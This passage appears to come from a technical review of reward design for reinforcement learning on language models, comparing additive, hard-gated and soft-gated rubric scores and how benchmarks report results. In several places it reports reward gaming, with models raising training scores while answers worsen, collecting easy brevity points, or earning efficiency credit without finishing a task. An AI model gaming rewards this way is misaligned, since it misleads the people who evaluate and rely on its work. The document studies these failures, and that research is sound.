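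The comparison doesn't show whether the veto helped, because RLR³ also adds partial credit for intermediate facts, a trained judge and rescaling, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices remove the veto alone. The judge tests are good evidence that hiding the target and using program checks reduce false credit, but they don't test the veto.

### False credit and how a soft gate limits it

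A designer can make the score less sensitive to each of the judge's verdicts instead of making the verdicts more reliable. Lv and colleagues do this with a method called GEAR. It addresses what they call false credit propagation, where a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that justifies them is absent.

Suppose the purchasing manager's rubric also gives 2 points for explaining what caused the price difference, with getting the difference right as a strong prerequisite. An answer gets the difference wrong but explains it clearly and sensibly. The judge scores the figure at 0.1 and the explanation at 0.9. Under additive scoring, the explanation earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, even though it almost certainly explains a difference that doesn't exist.

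GEAR treats the judge's scores as probabilities. For a criterion with score $p_i$ and a single prerequisite with adjusted score $q_j$, its formula reduces to

$$q_i = p_i\,\big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda\big)$$

The first term in the brackets covers the case where the prerequisite is met and the dependent credit counts in full. The second covers the case where it isn't, and only the fraction $\lambda$ survives. With the default of 0.2 for a strong prerequisite, the explanation gets

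$$0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.252$$

and earns about 0.5 points instead of 1.8. A hard gate would give it nothing.

The calculation starts with the criteria that have no prerequisites and reaches each other criterion only after its prerequisites have their adjusted scores. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with the adjusted scores in place of the judge's.

When a criterion has several prerequisites, multiplying their brackets treats them as independent. For example, a conclusion may depend entirely on two criteria that both depend entirely on the same fact. If that fact has a 50% chance of being true, the conclusion should keep half its credit, but the formula leaves it a quarter. This rarely mattered in practice, and on HealthBench the formula's rewards had a correlation of 0.997 with those from an exact calculation.

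When the judge is unsure, a soft gate changes the score gradually. If the judge's score for the price difference rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 raises the explanation's score from 0 to 0.9, while GEAR's soft gate raises it from 0.50 to 0.58.

This helps only if the judge is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the judge scored every right output at 0.9 and every wrong one at 0.1. With a retention factor of 0.2, the right polished output would always score 0.91 and the wrong polished one 0.19, with no random variation. If the judge instead gives scores of 1 or 0 and is wrong 10% of the time, as in the original example, the averages are the same, but the right polished output's standard deviation is 0.27, only slightly below the hard gate's 0.30. In GEAR's HealthBench runs, the judge writes down the probability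 alongside its yes/no decision, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the reward depends on how well calibrated that probability is.

Losses from soft gates also compound. A strong prerequisite that the judge scores at 0.9 leaves 92% of the dependent credit, but five such prerequisites leave only 66%, even though the judge rates each one as probably met.

### Testing soft and hard gates

Lv and colleagues trained models with addition, a hard gate and GEAR, keeping the criteria, the judge and the training settings the same. They used HealthBench, WritingBench (long-form writing) and PLawBench (legal case analysis), and held back part of each for testing. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks:

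| Model | Addition | Hard gate | Soft gate (GEAR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.1 | 66.7 | 75.8 |

The first two rows average three runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points, and the third row uses single runs. The rows ranked in the same order on every benchmark for every model. Replacing the combining rule with GEAR in three existing training methods, including the explicit version from Gunjal and colleagues, raised the averages by 5.5 to 6.4 points.

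A control experiment kept the number and types of links between criteria but attached them to random pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B this averaged 65.6, slightly worse than addition. Reducing credit didn't help by itself, and the links had to connect criteria that depend on each other. Keeping the right links but giving them all the same retention factor averaged 70.0, so more than half of the gain came from linking the right criteria and the rest from setting the strength of each link.

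The final scores come from the benchmarks' own rubrics, and HealthBench adds up the points. That makes GEAR's advantage more surprising, because additive training optimizes for a sum directly, yet it scored lower. But the sum could rise even if the model's core mistakes stayed the same, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the core criteria or the secondary ones.

Another reason for caution is that both judges come from the same model family. Qwen3-8B scored the outputs during training, and Qwen3-32B scored the final ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that scores from a judge related to the training judge showed most of the gain from additive training but much less of the harm. A 6-point gain would be more convincing if it also appeared in scores from an unrelated judge or human raters.

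### Why did the hard gate do worse than addition?

Lv and colleagues suggest that the hard gate discarded valid partial credit because the judge's verdicts were noisy. For linked pairs in which the judge scored both the prerequisite and the dependent criterion at 0.5 or more, they calculated how much of the dependent criterion's score each method kept. The hard gate kept 19%, GEAR kept 27%, and addition kept all of it by definition.

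Judge error on the pair itself can't explain figures that low. Under GEAR's formula, a criterion with one strong prerequisite that scores at least 0.5 keeps at least 60% of its credit. Since the average is 27%, most of these criteria must have lost credit through something else, such as another prerequisite or a condition further back.

The measure checks each link separately, so it counts a pair as satisfied even if the dependent criterion has four other prerequisites and three of them failed. It also counts a criterion with five prerequisites up to five times. Suppose, for example, that every dependent criterion has five strong prerequisites, each met 66% of the time independently, and the judge is always right. If one is met, a hard gate keeps the credit only if the other four are too, which happens 0.66⁴ = 19% of the time. GEAR keeps (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2)⁴ = 28% of the credit on average.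 A perfect judge could therefore produce almost exactly the published figures. The real graphs vary, so this doesn't prove that the judge was accurate, but the 19% isn't evidence of noisy verdicts, and much of the missing credit may have been correctly withheld.

The graphs have many links. On HealthBench, the average rubric has 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links. An 8-billion-parameter model built the graphs by labelling each criterion's role and then identifying which pairs were linked.

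The appendices describe the hard gate as the same graph with every link turned into an all-or-nothing mask. On HealthBench, the hard gate also uses the judge's yes/no decisions where GEAR uses probabilities. The experiment therefore doesn't test gating style on correctness alone.

The hard gate treats weak and strong prerequisites the same. When a weak one fails, GEAR leaves 60% of the dependent credit, but the hard gate removes all of it.

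Many of the links also connect two core criteria. Most criteria are core under the instructions for WritingBench, and those for PLawBench treat the facts, the reasoning, the legal basis and the conclusion as core. A legal answer with the right conclusion can therefore lose the points for that conclusion because its reasoning failed. Conditional credit in the usual sense would keep those points and withhold only those for secondary criteria.

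The links can also cancel penalties, because a penalty may depend on a core criterion. Suppose an answer earns 5 points for naming the right diagnosis and loses 5 for recommending a dangerous drug, and the graph makes the penalty depend on the diagnosis. An answer that gets the diagnosis wrong and recommends the drug scores −5 on these two criteria under addition but 0 under the hard gate. Cancelling a penalty makes sense when it doesn't apply to the answer, but here the wrong diagnosis cancels a penalty that should apply.

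The number of links can't be the whole explanation, though. PLawBench's rubrics average only four criteria and two links, so there are few prerequisites to accumulate, yet with Qwen2.5-7B the hard gate lost 3.4 points there, more than on the other two benchmarks. PLawBench's criteria earn partial credit, but an all-or-nothing mask must count a half-complete summary of the facts as a pass or a fail. That loss of detail may matter more than the number of links, although with only 50 test questions the difference between benchmarks could also be chance.

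The best evidence about strictness comes from another experiment, in which Lv and colleagues kept the soft formula but varied how much credit a failed prerequisite leaves. The table adds the hard gate for comparison. False credit is the average share of the available points that a dependent criterion moved when the judge scored its prerequisite below 0.5:

| Rule | Kept after a strong prerequisite fails | Kept after a weak one fails | False credit | Average score |
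| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 9.22% | 66.4 |
| Half strength | 45% | 77% | 1.58% | 70.7 |
| Default GEAR | 20% | 60% | 0.32% | 72.6 |
| Double strength | 4% | 36% | 0.11% | 71.6 |
| Four times strength | 0.2% | 13% | 0.05% | 68.0 |
| Hard gate | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 64.0 |

At four times the default strength, the soft rule removes almost all the dependent credit when a strong prerequisite fails, and it gives almost as little false credit as the hard gate. It still beats addition by 1.6 points and the hard gate by 4.0. Unlike the hard gate, this stricter soft rule uses the judge's scores without converting them to passes and fails, and it leaves a little credit when a weak prerequisite fails. One or both of these differences must account for the 4.0 points.

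The result is evidence against this particular hard gate, but not good evidence against withholding secondary credit when a core criterion fails. Even a very strict soft gate that withheld this credit had some benefit. An ordinary gate, like the one in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, depends on a single score, whereas a criterion in GEAR's graph can lose its credit if the judge is wrong about any of its prerequisites or any of their prerequisites. A fairer test would keep only the links from core to secondary criteria and compare hard and soft gates using the same judge.

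### Does rewording the criteria work as well?

Lv and colleagues compared ways of combining the judge's scores, not ways of wording the criteria, so their results don't show how well it works to write the condition into each secondary criterion and add up the points as usual. This method gives the same scores as a gate in the formula if the judge makes no mistakes, but with an imperfect judge, the two methods can differ in how noisy the scores are even when the averages are the same.

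Suppose again that correctness is worth half the score and the judge gets it wrong 10% of the time, but now four reworded secondary criteria share the other half, and each needs its own verdict on correctness. If the errors are independent, a right polished output still averages 0.90 and a wrong polished one 0.10, the same as under a gate. The separate verdicts make the reworded criteria inconsistent, but they also make the total less noisy. The right output's standard deviation is 0.17 instead of 0.30, because a mistake on a secondary criterion removes only an eighth of the score, while a mistake on the core criterion removes half.

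The benefit disappears if the judge makes the same mistake on all five criteria, which is more likely when it scores them together. In GEAR's experiments, the judge scored up to four criteria in one call. Separate calls might make the errors more independent, but they would check the same fact five times. If a designer is going to collect five verdicts on correctness anyway, using their majority for a single gate would be even more accurate. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the gated score's standard deviation falls to about 0.09.

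## What if almost no output passes the gate?

Even with a perfect judge, a gate can leave a model with nothing to learn from. Group-relative training depends on differences between outputs for the same prompt, and if correctness is the only core criterion, every wrong output scores zero. When each output has a chance $p$ of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all eight in a group fail is $(1-p)^8$. The last column of the table gives the group size that would make at least one pass 95% likely:

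| Chance that an output passes | Chance that all eight fail | Group size for a 95% chance of a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% | 299 |
| 10% | 43% | 29 |
| 20% | 17% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |

Whether a group is likely to contain a pass depends on the pass rate for its prompt rather than the average across prompts. A model that always passes on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest averages 10%, but 90% of its groups contain no pass, and larger groups wouldn't help.

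A veto makes the problem worse when there are several core criteria. Suppose there are five, and an output has an independent 50% chance of meeting each. Only 3% of outputs meet all five, so in 78% of groups of eight, every output fails and scores zero. Conditional credit keeps the core points, so the eight outputs would almost never all tie.

Losing these groups doesn't always hurt the result. In the single-group version of ProRubric, about two thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards, yet the model's appropriateness was as high as in the version with several groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a checkpoint's relative performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. But a weaker model fails more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that losing the groups lowered performance.

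### Telling wrong outputs apart

Under additive credit, wrong outputs still differ in their secondary points, so training continues on prompts the model can't yet solve. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries, using a group of eight rewrites for each question. A yes/no reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, while a graded reward varied within 44% and improved retrieval by up to 6.7% over yes/no rewards. The graded reward combined a finer measure of retrieval with rubric points for qualities such as keeping the question's intent. The finer measure is partial credit for the core task, so the gain may not come from the rubric points.

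All eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If this figure and the 6.5% describe the same training run, all eight must have succeeded in about 75% of groups, and the signal was missing mostly because questions were too easy. Conditional credit would lose less signal on those questions than a yes/no reward, because correct outputs can still differ in their secondary points.

In physics, extra points for wrong answers seem to have done harm. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a yes/no reward for the final answer with one that added terms for formatting, consistent units, well-formed symbols and conservation laws. The yes/no reward did better on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 percentage points, and tied on the fourth. Yang argues that the extra terms matter only when they change the order of outputs within a group, and that most of these changes are among wrong answers,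 where they reward form more than physics. However, training excluded problems that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total, so the extra terms had little chance to help where a yes/no reward gives no signal.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) lets a reward model distinguish between wrong answers but keeps its scores within limits set by a program that checks correctness. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the reward model ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 79% of the time on average. That doesn't show whether it can rank wrong answers against each other, as it must in a group with no right answer. If training divides by the standard deviation, limiting the scores to a narrow range doesn't weaken their effect in such a group, for the same reason that lowering the weight on brevity doesn't.

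### A search agent with gated behaviour points

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes problems with both ungated points and rewards that stay at zero. The book's main example is a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search tool. Its core score was F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma added points for basing the answer on retrieved text and subtracted points for searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

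With these terms simply added, the training score reached about 0.50 by step 1,000 and the agent based more of its answers on retrieved text. But its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302 its outputs hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The new reward put the behaviour terms behind a smooth gate. With $F$ for the F1 score, $B$ for the behaviour points minus the penalties, and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function,

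$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

The factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ is 0 when the answer is completely wrong, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. An agent that searches well, with $B$ at 0.5, therefore gets 0 for a completely wrong answer, compared with 0.5 under the sum. It gets 1.37 for a perfect answer.

Among partly right answers, good behaviour can still make up for lower correctness. With $B$ at 0.5, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 scores 0.66, which beats an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and no behaviour points. The gate also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so a failed attempt with twenty repeated searches scores the same as a careful failed attempt. If penalties were heavy enough to bring $B$ to −1.5, a perfect answer would score −0.10, less than a completely wrong one.

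Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from gaining reward while getting worse. In a later comparison, training on F1 alone collapsed around step 600, while training on the ungated sum didn't collapse but reached lower accuracy than training on the gated reward. The earlier ungated run had collapsed twice. The later one probably didn't because it kept Clip-Cov, which Verma had since added to keep the model exploring. If so, the missing gate may explain the lower accuracy but not the earlier collapses.

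The book is a useful record of failures, but weak evidence about the size of the gate's effect. It is one practitioner's account of runs on one to eight GPUs, and it describes the results of this comparison in words such as "survives but worse". Early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, so the margin of error was about ±16 percentage points. The best version of the agent scored 30.8% and 23.1% in two later evaluations with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma hasn't been able to reconcile the two results. The 7.7-point gap between them is larger than the 6.9-point drop that the book attributes to the ungated reward.

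Verma also warns that the gate works only if the agent sometimes gets answers at least partly right. If F1 is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate stays shut and training is back at a cold start, with no successes for the model to learn from. In the book's first serious run, for example, the task was too hard for the model, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

A reward of zero doesn't always mean a run has failed, though. A 32-billion-parameter model that Verma trained on competition mathematics had zero reward on about 70% of its steps. Verma nearly stopped the run, but the mean reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning. The book recommends separately logging the share of groups in which every output fails and the share in which every output passes, because the first calls for easier tasks and the second for harder ones.

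### Partial credit within the core

A designer can keep the gate on secondary points and give partial credit for the core criterion itself. Wrong outputs then differ by how close they came, but the model has less reason to get everything right. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tested this trade-off on instructions with several requirements. They trained Llama 4 Maverick with an all-or-nothing reward for meeting every criterion, a fractional reward for the share of criteria met, and an equal mix of the two. The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion:

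| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Published average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The mixed row contains an error. Its three categories average 52.8, but the published average is the same as the figure for complex instructions, so one of those two numbers was probably copied by mistake. If 52.8 is the correct average, the mixed reward did slightly worse than the fractional one, and the results don't improve steadily as the reward gets stricter.

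The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the fractional reward scored 8 points higher on instructions from earlier turns. On complex instructions, the fractional reward left the model 10.9 points worse than before training. Repeating each run would show whether these differences are reliable. He and colleagues point out that the benchmark favours the all-or-nothing reward because it also scores responses all-or-nothing.

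The untrained model already passed about half the time. If the training prompts were similarly hard, most groups would have contained both passes and failures, and a strict reward would have removed little of the training signal. The experiment therefore supports using a strict reward for a model that often succeeds, but not for one that almost never does.

In programming, partial credit seems to help mainly at the start. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests passed with a reward for passing all of them. The partial reward sped up early learning, but by the end, the model trained with it was slightly more likely to solve a task in one attempt and less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. In the main experiment, the two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 training tasks.

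### Getting the first successes

Partial credit may not be enough when the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that their model couldn't solve at all. Methods that use finer-grained rewards, incentives for varied answers and better credit for individual steps all failed to get learning started. The model began to learn when they added easier examples to the training set, and it eventually solved the hard version. They tested only one task and had to write their own versions of several methods, but the result shows that giving wrong answers different scores doesn't necessarily lead a model to a right one.

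Someone has to find or write the easier tasks, and those tasks have to teach the skill that the hard task needs. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) makes a hard problem easier by giving the model the beginning of a reference solution. The model usually succeeds more often when it gets more of the solution. This method suits mathematics better than medical advice or writing, where a good answer can start in many ways.

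*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) instead takes the opening steps from the model's own attempts and aims for a pass rate of 50%. A group of eight outputs gives 16 pairs of a right and a wrong output to compare if four pass, but only seven if one passes. The method discards groups with no passes, so it can't help with tasks the model never solves. Resampling until a group has mixed results, as DAPO does, has the same limit and moves training away from the hardest prompts.

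Supervised training on good examples can produce the first successes directly. Verma's search agent needed this training before its outputs were well formed enough to score. But it requires demonstrations, and imitation alone won't take a model beyond the people or models that wrote them. It can also damage other abilities. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it lowered the 8B model's science score.

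### Tightening the gate during training

A designer can also start with a lenient reward and make it stricter once the model begins to succeed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles for 100 steps with credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model improved faster and more steadily than one trained on complete solutions from the start, which sometimes got worse late in training. But the designer has to choose when to switch. If the switch comes too early, most groups still fail, and if it comes too late, the model has spent more time learning to produce partial solutions.

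For agents that fill in web forms, Verma recommends leaving some terms outside the gate. Penalties for malformed tool calls, unsafe actions and endless loops apply even when the task fails. This restores the penalties that the search agent's gate removed from wrong answers. Points for efficiency count only if the agent finishes the task or a program confirms real progress, such as correct values in the form. Because progress alone can open the gate, an agent could earn efficiency points without submitting the form. In this design, the gate can be soft at first and become hard once the agent sometimes succeeds. The chapter doesn't report a test of the design.

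A trainer could use the same schedule for secondary credit in an ordinary rubric, for instance by lowering the retention factor in Lv and colleagues' soft gate as the pass rate rises. This is riskier than starting with partial credit for the core, because a lenient phase as long as the one in *RL Grokking Recipe* could teach a model the habits that the gate is meant to prevent. In the GDPO experiments, the small model learned to collect the brevity points within about 100 steps.

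## Which criteria should be gates, and how should scores be reported?

A designer has to decide which criteria should be gates before deciding how strict each gate should be. For each criterion, it helps to ask whether the user would reject an output that failed only that criterion, whether the judge can assess it reliably, and whether the other criteria lose their value if it isn't met.

A criterion is secondary if the user wouldn't reject an output for failing it. If the user would, but the judge can't reliably tell whether an output meets it, the criterion is core but will make a poor hard gate until the designer finds a better way to check it. The answer to the last question determines which points should depend on the gate. In the purchasing manager's rubric, a neat table is worthless if the price difference is wrong, but naming the right supplier still has some value, so conditional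 credit fits better than a veto.

Sometimes the user's request doesn't mention the core criterion. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday online tasks. In one, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and asks for a quick check of the market. If local rules forbid such rentals, the plan fails however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol noted only that the property had to be legally eligible and didn't check the rules. A rubric that covered only what the user asked for would miss this omission.

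### Four kinds of output

| Output and criterion | Would the user reject it? | Can the judge decide? | Do other criteria lose their value? | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical triage: right level of urgency | Yes | Usually, with a physician's answer for the case | Most of them | Gate |
| Program: passes the tests | Yes | Yes, by running them | Speed and style do | Gate |
| Literature survey: includes a particular finding | Rarely | Usually | No | Added points |
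| Literature survey: the source supports the claim | Not for one lapse | Fairly well | Only for that claim | Gate on that claim's points |
| Short story: convincing characters | Depends on the reader | Poorly | No | Added points |

If a triage answer tells a parent to wait when a baby needs emergency care, good advice about fluids doesn't help and may falsely reassure the parent, so the emergency referral should be a gate. A dangerous drug dose would justify a second gate, but leaving out a possible cause usually wouldn't. Making the referral easy to find is also core, because a parent who misses it in a long answer is no better off than one who never got it.

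For a program, the designer also has to decide which faults are serious enough to block a pass. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, labels each criterion by severity. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical". Failing a major, minor or extra-credit criterion lowers a separate partial-credit score but does not block a pass.

A literature survey that misses one finding is still useful, which may be why additive scoring did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA. An unsupported claim is worse than a missing one, but it doesn't invalidate the other findings. A designer can therefore give points for each finding only if the cited source supports it. In EverydayBench, the judge agreed with human annotators on whether a web page supported a claim at a level of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the annotators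 agreed with each other at 0.81. Huang and colleagues don't fail the whole output over a failed source check, because a single failure, such as a page that won't load, may matter little overall.

Readers of a short story often want strengths to offset weaknesses, as when good prose makes up for a thin plot. The judge is also less reliable here. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash rate chatbot answers for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, it was usually within one level of the right rating but matched it only 38% to 58% of the time. A one-level error can be enough to open or close a gate. Writing was also the only domain where additive training raised appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

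A story can still have a gate if the request sets a firm limit. For example, if a competition rejects entries over 1,000 words, length is a core criterion. A program should count the words, because the judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's test recognised only 14% of the answers labelled too long.

### When a machine reads the output

Format is core when another program has to read the output. If a payment system requires a field called "amount" and the file doesn't contain one, the system can't use the other fields either. A program can check for the field almost perfectly, so a format gate easily passes the test. A gate that requires a heading in a message to a person fails the test, because the person can read the message without one.

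EverydayBench scores every component of a task at zero if the output violates the required format. This affected weaker agents far more, as six low-cost configurations delivered no valid file in 7.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% for four high-scoring ones. One file from Qwen3.7-Plus, about a venture portfolio, lacked a required field. If a person were going to read that file, scoring every component at zero would be too harsh.

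### Safety as a gate

A correct and helpful answer can still be unacceptable because it helps someone cause harm. Many models learn to deal with this by refusing requests that seem malicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a different approach that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It judges the safety of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, and multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

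$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. An answer with a severe violation gets $s = 0$ and earns no reward, however helpful it is. One with a minor violation gets an intermediate $s$ and loses part of the reward, so safety is a soft gate that becomes a veto for the worst violations.

Multiplication alone would give a harmful answer and a useless refusal the same score, about 0. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting indirect help in $h$. If a user asks how to set off a pyrotechnic charge remotely, the model can withhold the electrical specifications but explain which safety standards apply and offer to draft questions for the supplier. A refusal of this kind might have an $h$ of 0.6 and an $s$ of 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model can still earn reward safely under the gate.

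The formula is looser than the stated aim of being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy. An answer with an $h$ of 1 and an $s$ of 0.7 scores 0.7, more than the safe refusal scores, so helpfulness can compensate for a minor violation. Setting the reward to 0 whenever $s$ is below 1 would prevent that, but every borderline safety verdict would then decide whether the answer could earn any reward.

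Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with the new method and the other with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the second's. They found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The new method also changed the example answers used before reinforcement learning, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't show whether multiplying scores works better than adding them.

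Later OpenAI documents report results without giving a reward formula. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model improves on GPT-5.6 Sol both in responding safely to unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals, but doesn't say whether the reward is still a product. OpenAI also trained the model so that it can apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high-risk. Outside OpenAI, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

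A safety gate can also reject acceptable answers. OpenAI investigated a low score in its tests of GPT-5.5 and traced it to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. Passing the gate also doesn't make an answer good. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health and self-harm tests check only whether the model violated a policy, not whether its response helped the user.

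Agents can cause harm while completing a task correctly. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, an agent might leak a secret access key while pushing a repository to GitLab as instructed. Most users would reject that result, so a criterion that forbids the leak passes the first part of the gate test. The benchmark audits such side effects in separate safety reports.

### One set of outputs, two headlines

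A benchmark can report the share of tasks a model fully completes or the model's average partial score. OSWorld 2.0 reports both for its 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, and the partial score gives credit for the checkpoints met. Full completion requires a perfect score.

As *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the two measures, a fully completed task counts as 1 in both. If $B$ is the full-completion rate and $u$ is the average score on unfinished tasks, the partial score is therefore

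$$P = B + (1-B)\,u$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to work out $u$. "Batched" agents could take several actions in each step:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
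| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |

The same results could be reported as the best agent failing four tasks in five or as it doing more than half the work. The choice of rule also affects comparisons between agents. The batched version of Claude Opus 4.7 has a clear lead over GPT-5.5 in full completion, at 5.2 percentage points, but the lead disappears in partial score. It is 0.6 points behind on that measure, a difference that could easily be chance with only 108 tasks.

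The scoring rule also affects conclusions about what improves an agent. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 batch its actions raised its full-completion rate by 4.3 points, but its partial score hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and its partial score was only about 5 points higher, but its full-completion rate was more than one and a half times GPT-5.5's.

In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% full completion and a 53.3% partial score for its largest model, which puts it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on full completion but behind on partial score. These were separate runs, so the small differences may not mean much. Later results may also use different tasks; *RSIAgent*, for example, used an August release and only 82 of the tasks.

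Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, publish both measures for a rubric benchmark. It has 160 accounting tasks with 13.7 equally weighted criteria each on average. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion:

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Attempts that met every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% |
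| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% |

Second and third place swap, but the difference between those two models is not statistically reliable on either measure. Lower in the table, Claude Opus 4.8 meets significantly more criteria than Grok 4.5, yet the two complete the same share of attempts. The order also reverses in *Bank-World*, where Gemini leads Claude Opus in average single-turn reward but trails it in full passes.

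Relaxing a strict score doesn't always change the ranking. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compares a strict and a relaxed version of its score for three agents. The relaxed version raises Claude Opus 4.6 from 38.5 to 50.2 and o3-deep-research by less than 0.1. This halves the gap between the two but leaves all three agents in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on at least one criterion in 29 of 70 attempts, and o3-deep-research did so in 7.

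The best headline figure depends on what the criteria are. *APEX-Agents* (2026) leads with the full-completion rate because all its criteria are must-haves, and recommends the share of criteria met as a more informative signal for training. Benchek and colleagues lead with the share of criteria met because it separates models that nearly finish from those that fail outright. That is a reasonable choice for comparing models when the best one completes under 10% of attempts, but an employer who wants finished accounts needs the full-completion rate.

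If a rubric mixes core and secondary criteria, the partial score lets secondary points compensate for a core failure, and full completion turns every minor criterion into a gate. A core pass rate, like the one in *sudo L7*, avoids both problems. EverydayBench compromises by passing a task if its overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5. Strong components can therefore make up for a mediocre one, unless it scores below 3.

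### Reporting correctness and quality separately

Reporting the core pass rate and the secondary quality of passing outputs as two numbers lets readers apply their own priorities. Suppose a rubric has one core criterion with a share $c$ of the points. If a model passes a share $p$ of tasks and earns an average share $q$ of the secondary points on those, its average under conditional credit is

$$p\,\big(c + (1-c)\,q\big)$$

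A reader who cares more about style than the designer did can lower $c$ and recalculate. They can't do this from a single average, because many combinations of $p$ and $q$ produce the same number.

The trap is that $q$ covers different tasks for different models. Suppose model A passes 90 of 100 tasks with an average style score of 0.70, while model B passes only the 30 easiest, with an average of 0.85. B seems to be the better writer. But on those 30 tasks, A scores 0.90:

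| Tasks | Model A's style | Model B's style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 easiest | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 60 harder ones that only A passes | 0.60 | None passed |
| All tasks the model passes | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A's average style score is lower only because A also solves harder tasks, where its writing is worse. If A failed those 60 tasks, its reported style score would rise to 0.90. A fair comparison of secondary quality uses only the tasks that both models pass. A good report would therefore give the number of tasks each model passes, 90 for A and 30 for B, and their style scores on the 30 tasks they share, 0.90 for A and 0.85 for B.

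Yuan and colleagues' automated results carry this risk, because they average each model's helpfulness over only its own safe answers. In their comparison of OpenAI's o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, this probably puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because it answered more of the dual-use and malicious requests safely, and safe answers to such requests often have to withhold what the user wants. GPT-5's higher helpfulness is therefore more convincing than if it had answered fewer requests safely. Their finding that GPT-5's unsafe answers were less severe has a similar weakness, because the two models gave unsafe answers to different requests.

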